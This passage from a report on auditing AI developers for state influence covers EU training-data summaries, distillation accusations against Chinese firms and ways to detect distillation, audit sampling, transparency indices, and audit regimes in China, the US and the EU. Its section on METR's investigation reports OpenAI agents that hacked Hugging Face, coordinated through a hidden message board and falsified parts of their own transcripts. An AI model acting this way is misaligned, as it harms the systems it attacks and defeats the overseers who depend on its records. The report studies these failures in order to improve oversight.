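| Web pages | Its crawlers, the dates, and the top 10 per cent of domains by amount of content (less for small firms) | The other domains and all individual pages |
| Private datasets | Whether it licensed data or obtained it from others, with a general description | The contents |
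| Users' data | Whether it trained on prompts or on data from its other services | Whose data, and how much |
| Synthetic data | Which models on the market generated it | The prompts and answers |

The template is somewhat useful for auditing a state-directed developer because it records the developer's position on users' prompts. But nobody has to verify a summary before it is published, and the template has no entry for material that a government supplied or selected. A state newspaper's website might also fall outside the top 10 per cent.

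Compliance has been patchy. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group at Trinity College Dublin, looked for summaries as enforcement began in August 2026. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reports that they were very difficult to find, even when they existed. The researchers found those from Google, Anthropic and Mistral almost by accident. AIAL's online tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra among the models without a discoverable summary.

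Kieran Maynard, who compiles the filings on a personal blog, counted eleven models from seven developers: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Hugging Face, Switzerland's Swiss AI and Poland's SpeakLeash. None of the developers is Chinese, but this is only weak evidence that Chinese developers have published nothing, because the same count listed Anthropic and Mistral as missing.

Regulators can now ask for information that the public doesn't see. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

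### Did Chinese developers train on American models?

The best-known dispute over training data concerns distillation, or training on another model's output. On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The three American agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok to train their own models, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The public evidence comes mainly from account logs and resemblances between models, and the agencies have not published most of their own evidence.

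The account logs belong to the American companies. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Its September report gave much larger totals. Anthropic based the February attribution on IP addresses, request metadata, and in some cases similar observations by other companies. It said it had traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers, and that MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

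Anthropic said some of the DeepSeek requests asked Claude for "censorship-safe alternatives" to politically sensitive questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train DeepSeek's models to steer conversations away from such subjects. If so, this would be unusually direct evidence of deliberate political training, though not of an official order. But Anthropic has not published the logs, and such logs show only that someone collected Claude's answers, so how they were used has to be inferred.

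Outsiders can look for evidence that a model was trained on another model's answers by checking how closely the two resemble each other. In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied the membership score to the answers of several candidate "teachers", measuring how much more probable each answer was under the suspect model than under an earlier relative. The method picked the right teacher for all 19 models the researchers had distilled themselves, and for seven public models already known to have learned from DeepSeek-R1.

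When the researchers tested R1, OpenAI's o1 and an Alibaba model ranked near the top among the candidates. R1 also showed signs of using unusual Unicode characters, as o1 does. The researchers, one of whom works at OpenAI, call these results preliminary. Their method assumes a single teacher, and its accuracy at deciding whether any candidate was the teacher fell to about 60 per cent for teachers absent from its calibration. It also failed completely when given only R1's final answers without its reasoning, which is a problem because companies like OpenAI hide their closed models' full reasoning. For OpenAI's own open-weight model, GPT-OSS, the highest-ranked candidates were R1 and the same Alibaba model. Few people would take that as proof that OpenAI had copied them, and the researchers had no suitable earlier model for comparison.

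A resemblance could also arise without any secret accounts, since people post chatbots' answers online and developers crawl the web. Combining logs with a test of the model would be more convincing. In the short conference paper *Poster*, Chen and Du (2026) assume that the American company has logged the suspect's queries. They train 50 small models on the teacher's answers to those queries and 50 on independent answers, then check which group the suspect resembles. No single answer was reliable evidence, but 500 together separated the two groups perfectly. However, the suspects had the same base model and training procedure as the comparison models, which would rarely be true in a real case.

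A company can also plant a signal in its model's answers, much like a canary record. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) describes how to slightly alter a model's word choices so that any model trained on its answers picks up a detectable pattern. If Anthropic gave such answers only to suspicious accounts and the pattern then appeared in a Chinese open-weight model, that would link the accounts to the model's training.

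The advisory adds detail about which American models each company allegedly used and which skills it wanted, but outsiders can test little of this because the agencies don't show the logs or intelligence behind it. The agencies may have relied partly on the same company logs as Anthropic, so the advisory may not independently confirm Anthropic's claims.

Some of the agencies' dates also don't fit. They say that DeepSeek used models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released the first R1 in January 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models and given the wrong period. This mistake does not refute the accusation, but it is a reason to examine the underlying records.

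China rejected the advisory the next day. Its foreign ministry told the United States to "refrain from making unfounded accusations or smears" (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The commerce ministry called the claims groundless and described distillation as a common, neutral technique that American companies also use, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*. The reported responses do not address whether the six companies trained on Claude or GPT. Under the EU's template, a summary from DeepSeek or Moonshot would have to name any such models, and omitting them could expose the company to a fine.

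## Reviewing documents, logs and staff accounts

Auditors cannot check some claims by examining a model's answers or weights. To find out whether a company deletes old chats, or who approved a training dataset, they need to review the company's records and talk to the people who keep them. Accountants have long worked this way, and most of their methods also apply to AI audits.

### Checking a claim about deletion

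If a provider says only "We delete user prompts after 30 days," the claim is too vague to test. The 30 days could start when the user sends the prompt or closes the account, and the promise may not cover backups or copies held by a cloud host. The auditor first gets the provider to settle these points in writing, then breaks the claim into statements that a record could contradict.

| Statement | Record | Check |
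|---|---|---|
| The rule covers every system that holds prompts | The company's inventory of databases, logs and backups | Send marked prompts from test accounts and search for them in systems missing from the inventory |
| The deletion program ran every day | Its run logs | Look for missing days, and compare the logs with those of the server it ran on |
| No prompt older than 30 days remains | The databases | Find the oldest entry, and restore an old backup to see what it contains |
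| Subcontractors delete their copies | Contracts and deletion confirmations | Ask each subcontractor directly |
| Every exception has a valid reason | Approval files for prompts the company kept longer | Read a random sample |

A computer can search a whole log, but a person has to read the approval files. Suppose the company made 400 exceptions, for lawsuits or abuse inquiries, and the auditor reads 60 of the files. If 20 of the 400 have no valid reason, the auditor has a 96 per cent chance of reading at least one of them. If only two are invalid, the chance falls to 28 per cent. The auditor has to draw the sample from the full list, because a company that chose the files could leave out the invalid exceptions.

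An auditor who starts from the records can test only whether they are accurate. To find out what is missing from them, the auditor has to start from other evidence and work back to the records. The auditor can do this with the marked prompts or with simple arithmetic. If the service receives 10 million prompts a day and its databases hold 900 million, 30 days of prompts can account for only a third of them.

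The auditor interviews staff separately, without their managers, and asks about particular events. Asking a support worker when they last looked up an old complaint, and how old the chat was, is better than asking whether they follow the deletion policy, which invites a yes. If they remember reading a chat from three months earlier, either the deletion claim is false or the chat fell under an exception, and the auditor can look for the file. Most of these contradictions probably have ordinary explanations. Staff can also be sincere but wrong, as TikTok seems to have been when it told the Irish regulator that it stored no European data in China.

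At the end, the auditor might report that on 31 March the listed databases held no prompts older than 30 days except in 400 recorded cases, and that all 60 sampled files contained a valid reason.

### What developers publish

Most of the claims an auditor checks come from what the developer has published. Two recurring indices compare these documents. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, graded nine developers on evidence up to 3 June 2026. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a Stanford project, scored 13 companies, including Chinese ones for the first time, on what they disclose. AIgazine's *IBM hits 95 on AI transparency index while industry average drops* lists the scores.

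| Developer | Safety framework (July 2026) | Information sharing (July 2026) | Transparency score (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B− | B+ | 46% |
| OpenAI | C+ | B− | 35% |
| Google | C | B− | 41% |
| Meta | C− | D+ | 31% |
| Z.ai | D− | D | Not scored |
| Alibaba | D− | D | 26% |
| DeepSeek | F | D− | 32% |

A safety framework is a company's plan for recognising dangerous capabilities and deciding what to do about them. The Future of Life Institute reports that Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek have not published a safety framework or publicised a whistleblower policy. The leading American companies publish more on safety, but country alone doesn't explain the difference. The American company xAI got a D for information sharing, as did Z.ai and Alibaba, and France's Mistral came last overall.

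DeepSeek also scored a point higher than Meta for transparency, probably because it publishes detailed technical papers. The comparison may be slightly unfair to DeepSeek, because a company that writes its own report can add facts that outsiders would not find. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) explains that OpenAI, Google and Meta submitted their own reports, while the index team compiled those for DeepSeek, Alibaba and Anthropic.

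China has safety frameworks, though the best-known ones come from bodies other than individual companies. China's national cybersecurity standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and revised it a year later. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework for frontier models that sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu (now Z.ai), signed safety commitments covering testing and transparency. An auditor could hold the signatories to these commitments, but they are much less specific than a company's own plan.

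Z.ai has been the most forthcoming of the three Chinese developers and was the only one to answer the Future of Life Institute's survey. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) reported in December that Z.ai said it was developing a plan for existential risk. Seven months later, the reviewers still gave the company an F in that area and criticised it for deferring entirely to government guidance.

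American documents have weaknesses too. The institute says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development if their models approached certain dangers. An auditor therefore needs dated copies of company policies to judge each decision by the version in force at the time. Stanford University (2025) found the whole industry opaque about training data, computing power, how people use the models and the effects on society. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), transparency fell in 2025 after improving the year before.

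A high grade for publishing a document is no evidence that the company follows it. The grades also reveal little about state direction, because none of the institute's 37 indicators specifically covers government orders to a company.

### The Hugging Face investigation

Outsiders can rarely compare a developer's account with its internal records. An exception was the outside investigation of OpenAI's models after they hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. No law required OpenAI to allow the investigation. Goyal and colleagues point out that the incident did not even trigger mandatory reporting under California's AI safety law, SB 53, which defines reportable incidents narrowly.

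The investigators therefore had to negotiate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, could examine the period from 26 June to 13 July and answer seven questions:

- Which models took part, and were they meant for release?
- What instructions did they have?
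- What did they do, and in what order?
- How did they reason about it?
- Did they try to conceal their actions?
- Did they work together?
- Did the test itself contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last question. The terms excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well the safeguards worked, and how OpenAI handled the incident. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR acknowledged that a full investigation, including root causes, could take weeks or months. OpenAI offered two days at its offices, then invited the three back twice, for six days in total.

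The investigators interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, but could not query the model that carried out most of the attack. OpenAI said it had barred its own researchers from using that model as well. The investigators also could not search OpenAI's systems directly, so they had to request data and work with what the company supplied.

For anyone planning a document review, METR's most useful step was to test whether OpenAI's data was complete. OpenAI provided messages that the agents had left one another on an internal software system, along with about 285 transcripts of agents' reasoning and actions. It had selected the transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript each one came from. Fifteen of these messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three. OpenAI later traced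 six of the fifteen, then repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30 per cent of the activity.

OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler and broader search. This time the investigators linked 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in the collection. With one miss in 100, the 95 per cent upper bound on the missing share is about 4.7 per cent. Many transcripts had small gaps, so METR estimates that the collection records a little over 90 per cent of the activity.

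The first 285 transcripts may have been almost entirely accurate, but an investigator who only checked them for errors could have approved them and still missed about 70 per cent of what happened. METR found no sign that OpenAI had redacted the transcripts, and incomplete records are common in a large, fast-moving inquiry. But a company that wanted to mislead an auditor could hand over genuine but selective records.

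Even the larger set was not fully reliable, because the agents had falsified small parts of more than 7 per cent of the transcripts. METR saw only small, obvious cases but could not rule out others. The transcripts were also far too long for the three investigators to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have caught any. An auditor examining a state-directed developer should avoid relying on that developer's own model to sort the evidence.

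OpenAI used its right to remove non-public information to limit the public report to 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. In return, METR could state whether the cuts mattered, and it said that nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where the report noted it. METR took no fee, though it used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. It admitted that it had made some drafting and editing decisions partly to avoid deterring other companies from inviting investigators, but it stood by its conclusions.

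OpenAI's account covers some of what the terms excluded. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that one team saw an agent using the message system in late May, but that the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July were unaware of the messages' significance. OpenAI's longer technical report adds that on 27 June, staff responding to an alert linked it to agents using the system as an improvised message board, and advised that the test did not need to stop. An auditor who interviewed only the leaders could have received an honest account that left out what two other groups of staff knew.

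Goyal and colleagues call METR's work the sole external investigation. OpenAI also used CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was assisting OpenAI's lawyers.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), each requiring more evidence than the one before. These are different from the access levels AL1 to AL3.

| Level | Duration | Evidence the auditor needs | What the audit can catch | Rough cost |
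|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of the model, its reasoning text, written statements from the company, interviews with key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and glaring gaps between policies and other documents | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access, samples of logs and training data, records of decisions and incidents, interviews across departments | Carelessness, selective reporting of test results, and gaps between policy and practice in the areas sampled | $1 million or more |
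| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access, the training data, full computing records, internal messages about safety, interviews with any relevant employee | Most concealment, and large undisclosed training runs | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, attestation from hardware, unannounced inspections, several independent audit teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Several million dollars a year |

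An AAL-1 auditor accepts most of the company's statements at face value, while an AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence. The AAL-2 auditor repeats some of the company's tests and checks that the audited model is the one in use, but still assumes that the samples are representative and that the company is not actively lying. METR's investigation was as short as an AAL-1 audit but used some of the evidence expected at AAL-2, including internal logs and interviews. It covered a single incident, so it provides little evidence about the rest of the company.

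An AAL-3 audit could still miss sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring system itself. Brundage and colleagues say that a party who expects the company to cheat whenever it can would not rely on this level when the stakes are very high. A government worried about a rival's AI companies is likely to be that sceptical. AAL-4 is meant for such cases, and its methods include destroying sample chips to look for tampering and paying whistleblowers who report undeclared computing.

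In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

### When a state can forbid disclosure

Those dates depend on technology and money, and secrecy laws are a separate obstacle. AAL-1 is feasible almost anywhere, because a company can let outsiders query its model and see an organisation chart without revealing any secrets. That access is enough for a first look at how the model answers political questions, but auditors would have only the company's word on whether an official has given it orders.

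Auditors can also reach AAL-2 for ordinary claims. An auditor could check the 30-day deletion rule at a Chinese or an American company with a good chance of catching carelessness. But the assumption that the company is not lying fails on any subject covered by a secrecy order. Suppose one of the 400 exceptions in the earlier example was really a copy made for an intelligence service. A sample of 60 files has a 15 per cent chance of including it, and the reason recorded in the file would probably look ordinary.

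AAL-3 requires auditors to have the authority to examine any system, process or decision, and no company can grant that if the law bars it from showing some of its records. A Chinese developer would need Beijing's consent, and an American developer with secret government demands in its files would need Washington's. AAL-4 has the same problem, though Brundage and colleagues expect governments would have to take part at that level anyway, since one use they have in mind is verifying an agreement between the United States and China. So even when the technology is ready, an audit cannot reach the top two levels on this question unless the state that might be giving the orders agrees to the inspection.

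States sometimes agree to let foreign inspectors see records they had withheld. For more than a decade, China kept American regulators from fully inspecting the accounting firms that audit Chinese companies listed in New York. Under a 2020 American law, those companies faced removal from the exchanges, and in August 2022 Beijing signed an agreement to allow inspections. That December the American regulator said it had obtained complete access for the first time. However, those inspections covered audits of company accounts. Both governments had reasons to want investors to trust those accounts, but neither has a similar reason to show foreigners the demands its intelligence agencies make of AI developers.

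Without such an agreement, the auditor can at least state what was off limits. If the company's lawyers forbid questions about government demands, the auditor should report that, although a cautious lawyer would forbid them whether or not any demand existed. Some American companies have tried to signal secret orders by publishing a statement that they have never received one, which they can remove if they do. Reddit included such a statement in its transparency report for 2014 and left it out of the next one. Its chief executive said only that he had been advised not to comment either way. Readers had reason to suspect a secret order, but could not learn what any order covered.

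Some orders are never written down because an official gives them in conversation. They may still leave unexplained changes behind. A well-run company records who requested each change to a filter and why. If a filter starts blocking a politician's name and no record explains it, the auditor can ask about that specific change. An engineer may have skipped the record in a hurry, or the company may have been guessing what the regulator wanted.

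Staff who know the answer may put themselves at risk by giving it. China punishes people who leak intelligence secrets, and in the United States, someone who breaks the secrecy of a national security letter to obstruct an investigation can face up to five years in prison. Staff may also fear losing their jobs, particularly after OpenAI's disputed dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026.

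Confidentiality gives interviewed employees limited protection. If only three employees knew about an order and an audit report reveals it, the state can narrow its search to those three. The whistleblower payments proposed for AAL-4 could amount to paying people to commit a crime. An auditor who presses an employee about secret orders may put that person in danger. A denial would also be weak evidence, because an employee who knew of an order would have strong reason to deny it.

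## Who appoints the auditor and who can withhold the findings

The result of an audit depends partly on who selects the auditor, pays for the work, sets the questions, grants access and decides what to publish. Anyone who controls one of these steps may be able to keep a damaging fact out of the report. In METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI controlled or shared control of most of them.

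An audit meant to detect state direction is weakest when the suspected state, or a developer that has to obey it, controls most of the process. The table compares four current arrangements: China's filing system, an accord between the White House and six American companies, the European Union's AI Office, and a British and American test of the Chinese model Kimi K3.

| Control | China's filing system | White House accord | EU AI Office | Kimi K3 test |
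|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting the auditor | The regulator | The developer | The office, which can appoint independent experts | The two governments |
| Paying | The developer, at least for its own tests | The developer | The EU | The two governments |
| Setting the questions | The developer, within official quotas, and then the regulator | The developer and its auditor | The office, within the AI Act | The two governments |
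| Granting access | The developer, which the law obliges to cooperate | The developer | The developer, which risks a fine if it refuses | Moonshot, until it published the weights |
| Publishing | The regulator, which lists only the services that passed | The developer | The office, within confidentiality rules | The two governments |

### China's assessment before release

Article 17 of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) requires a security assessment and a filing from any service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. Under Article 19, the provider must explain its training data and algorithms to inspectors and give them technical help. Regulators can suspend a service if the provider refuses to correct a violation.

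In *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, Bit Wise described how filing works in practice, based on 2024 interviews with lawyers who had guided companies through it. The company submits a report on its own tests, along with its test questions and its list of blocked keywords. It also opens test accounts for the provincial branch of the CAC. Officials then question the model or, according to some of the lawyers, hire agencies to do it. If they are dissatisfied, the company retrains the model and it is tested again.

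No official document discloses the test questions. The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values* relays a *Financial Times* report that many concern politically sensitive topics and President Xi Jinping. An employee of a Hangzhou company said the tests took months of trial and error.

Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang wrote that many companies now merely register their assessments, while Matt Sheehan wrote that regulators withhold acceptance until they are satisfied with the model. Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan's view for chatbots open to the public, though the lawyers also said the procedure kept changing.

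The company's own tests follow a national standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China. The standard took effect on 1 November 2025 and sets quotas and pass marks.

| Test | Smallest allowed question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
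| Unsafe content | 2,000 questions | 1,000 graded by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers free of 31 listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |
| Training data | Not applicable | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images, checked by people | At least 96% acceptable |

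The 31 risks include incitement to subvert state power and harm to the national image, along with more familiar ones such as discrimination and breach of privacy. An outsider looking for state direction would fail some answers that pass this test.

A model that refuses every question about China will fail the third test, because that test's questions must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". The developer has to train the model to discuss these subjects in a way that also passes the first test. A low refusal rate in a Chinese model may therefore reflect more thorough political training rather than more freedom to answer.

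The 90 per cent pass mark applies to the model's output before any filtering. This gives developers a reason to train the official line into the weights, where it will also reach foreigners who download the model.

The samples are large enough that a model with only 88 per cent acceptable answers would pass a test of 1,000 random questions about 3 per cent of the time. The weakness is that the developer writes the questions. The standard also suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then retesting it, but a model improved using the test questions will score better on them than on new ones.

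Developers including DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and MiniMax also helped to write the standard, as did a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. According to *Translation Snapshot* (2025) by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, it is unclear how far companies will follow such standards while rushing to develop new models.

Some of the rules protect users. A provider that trains on users' chats must let them opt out, within four clicks if the option is in a menu. Assessors check at least 1,000 of the chats used for training, or a tenth of them, for records of consent. These requirements cover what the company does with the chats but don't address whether the government reads them.

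The public sees very little of this. According to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), 1,245 services had completed the filing by 31 October 2026, 133 of them in the previous two months. Another 955 apps that use an already filed model had completed a simpler registration. Each app must display the name and filing number of its model.

The CAC does not list failures. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company cannot really fail, because it can adjust the model and try again. Article 19 also forbids inspectors from leaking state or trade secrets. A user in Shanghai can therefore confirm that a chatbot passed, but can't find out how it scored or which answers officials made the company change. The state keeps the notes from those rounds of testing, which would be excellent evidence of state direction.

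### The White House accord

The American arrangement leaves nearly every control with the developer. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers in the two-page document:

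- Internal controls that monitor what models can do, including in hacking and in biological and chemical risks.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing.
- An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, so they will help write the criteria for their own audits, as Chinese developers did.

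The commitments had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the government's task force, the Super Intelligence Force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates they agreed on. Each company will form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. It will have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027 and will aim to hold a board committee meeting by the same date.

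The commitment sets no date for finishing an audit and no penalty for missing a deadline. A company could sign a contract with an auditor on 31 December, give the auditor nothing to examine until the summer, and still meet the commitment.

The auditor's job is also unclear. In the accord, the auditor assesses whether the company's controls work, and so could approve a testing procedure without prompting a model. The White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* instead describes the companies hiring someone "to monitor model safety", which could mean testing the models themselves.

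The task force's chair, Jay Clayton, is the Director of National Intelligence. The director and the attorney general jointly authorise surveillance under Section 702, so an auditor who found a demand for users' data under that law would be reporting on agencies that Clayton oversees. There is no sign that the task force has tried to influence an auditor. However, the risks named in the accord do not include government access to data, so an auditor could meet all its requirements without asking about such access.

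In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) objects that the accord does not specify who qualifies as an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could therefore hire a firm that helped design its controls to audit them, and two companies could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent review of the auditors' work.

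Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits and would gain customers if such rules became normal. The rules could also favour established audit firms over research groups such as METR, though Desai accepts that audits need people who understand how models behave as well as people who understand company controls. Whatever her motives, anyone can check her criticism by reading the two pages, which lack the definitions.

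### The EU AI Office

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the legal force that the accord lacks. Under the AI Act, it can require the developer of a general-purpose model to hand over documents and answer questions. If the replies are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if the office is investigating a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access through a programming interface or other technical means and ask for source code. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.

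The Commission's new power to fine developers also covers refusing access and giving misleading information. A developer could therefore face a large fine for turning away the AI Office, but it faces no legal penalty for refusing an auditor it hired under the White House accord.

The office began with the mildest of these powers, sending formal requests for information in August. A false answer could lead to a fine, but a company's written answers do not show what is happening on its servers, so the power to demand access matters more for checking a developer that might lie.

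A Chinese developer might be unable to comply fully. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. If Beijing treated the AI Office as such a body, DeepSeek would need Beijing's permission to hand over a server log. The Commission could fine the company or restrict the model in Europe, but neither penalty would get it the log.

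The office is also badly placed to investigate European governments. The AI Act leaves national security to the member states, so the office probably couldn't investigate a secret order from, say, the French intelligence service to a French developer. Because the office has to protect trade secrets, the public may also learn little about what developers tell it.

### Testing by a rival state

A government can also test another country's model without asking that country's permission. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of its hacking ability a week later. It was UK AISI's first standalone assessment of a Chinese model, according to Just Security.

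The two agencies controlled every part of the audit except access to the model. Moonshot had not yet published the weights, and the agencies said they ran only a selection of tests because of how the model was hosted. As a result, their estimate of the model's overall hacking ability rests on a single benchmark, ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks based on flaws in the software that powers the Chrome browser.

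*China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent, while leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The best models managed this on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. With no successes in 41 attempts, Kimi K3's true success rate on similar tasks could still be as high as 7 per cent.

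Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting a simulated attack on a company network. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

The US government could cite these low scores as evidence that American models are ahead, and the weak safeguards as a reason to restrict Chinese ones. The article in Just Security proposes using such tests to decide which Chinese models, developers and uses the United States should restrict. A tester whose results may lead to a trade ban needs to make them easy to check.

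Outsiders can check about half of this comparison. ExploitBench is public and Moonshot has since released the weights, so a laboratory in Beijing could repeat the test of Kimi K3. But outsiders cannot reproduce the 76.2 per cent. Shen reports that the American models are unnamed, and the agencies tested them with safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers cannot do.

The agencies were free to choose what to assess in Kimi K3, and they chose hacking. Their assessment doesn't cover political answers, training data or where users' chats go, although CAISI had scored an earlier Kimi model on its agreement with official Chinese claims.

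### Delayed results and dismissed researchers

A state tester that is independent of the developer may still withhold its findings. A former official who led AI diplomacy at the US State Department writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release. According to the official, the results then stayed inside the government for months because the leaders of the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, could not decide what to do. CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025, eight months after R1 came out.

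This is one person's account, and the author has a position to defend, since the article calls for restrictions on Chinese models and $60 million a year for CAISI. The account describes indecision, not a cover-up. R1 also appeared on 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office, when the department's leadership was changing. But because of the delay, companies had to decide whether to adopt R1 without findings the government already had, and they could hardly ask for findings they did not know existed. A rule that CAISI must publish by a fixed date, whatever it finds, would make such delays much harder.

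Developers can also use their power over staff to limit what an auditor learns. In early October, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported that some of the information may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation. The three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, all worked on safety.

ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports both sides. OpenAI said on 9 October that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

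The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said he was told he had been dismissed because of how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to make sure AI systems can still be monitored. The researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. The researchers feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety, and they urged the company to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors in.

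Both accounts could be partly true. An employee whose job is to talk to an auditor can still share something the rules forbid. OpenAI has not said what the three employees disclosed, so outsiders cannot tell whether the policy was reasonable or whether the employees broke it. The dismissals did not stop METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, because it had already come out in late August.

Even if OpenAI was entirely in the right, its employees now have reason to wonder which answers to an evaluator could get them fired, and that may affect the next investigation. Developers could reduce this worry by agreeing with the auditor before the interviews on what staff may discuss, and by promising in writing not to punish anyone who keeps to the agreement.

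### State auditors or private ones

The best argument for state auditors is that they can compel a developer to cooperate. The Commission can fine a company that hides a document, and the CAC can keep a chatbot offline, whereas a private firm cannot force a developer to answer. Governments also have secret evidence. If anyone outside China knows whether an official ordered DeepSeek to change an answer, it is probably an intelligence agency.

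The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that, with only about five leading laboratories to assess, a government body could be faster and more independent than a private audit industry built from scratch. But it also describes a proposal that would require CAISI to evaluate models before release without letting it block them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so the agency's legal powers would achieve very little if it had too few staff.

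A government that audits AI models is unlikely to use that power to expose itself. The Cyberspace Administration of China has some of the deepest access of any AI inspector and uses it partly to enforce the official line. Secret evidence can help a government decide which models its ministries should use, but it does little to convince anyone else. Readers of the American agencies' advisory on distillation, for example, mostly had to decide whether to trust the US government.

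Private auditors can keep more distance from governments. A firm in Switzerland would not have to ask Washington or Beijing for approval to report that an American or Chinese model favours its home government. Customers could also hire firms in several countries, so that no single government could easily silence them all.

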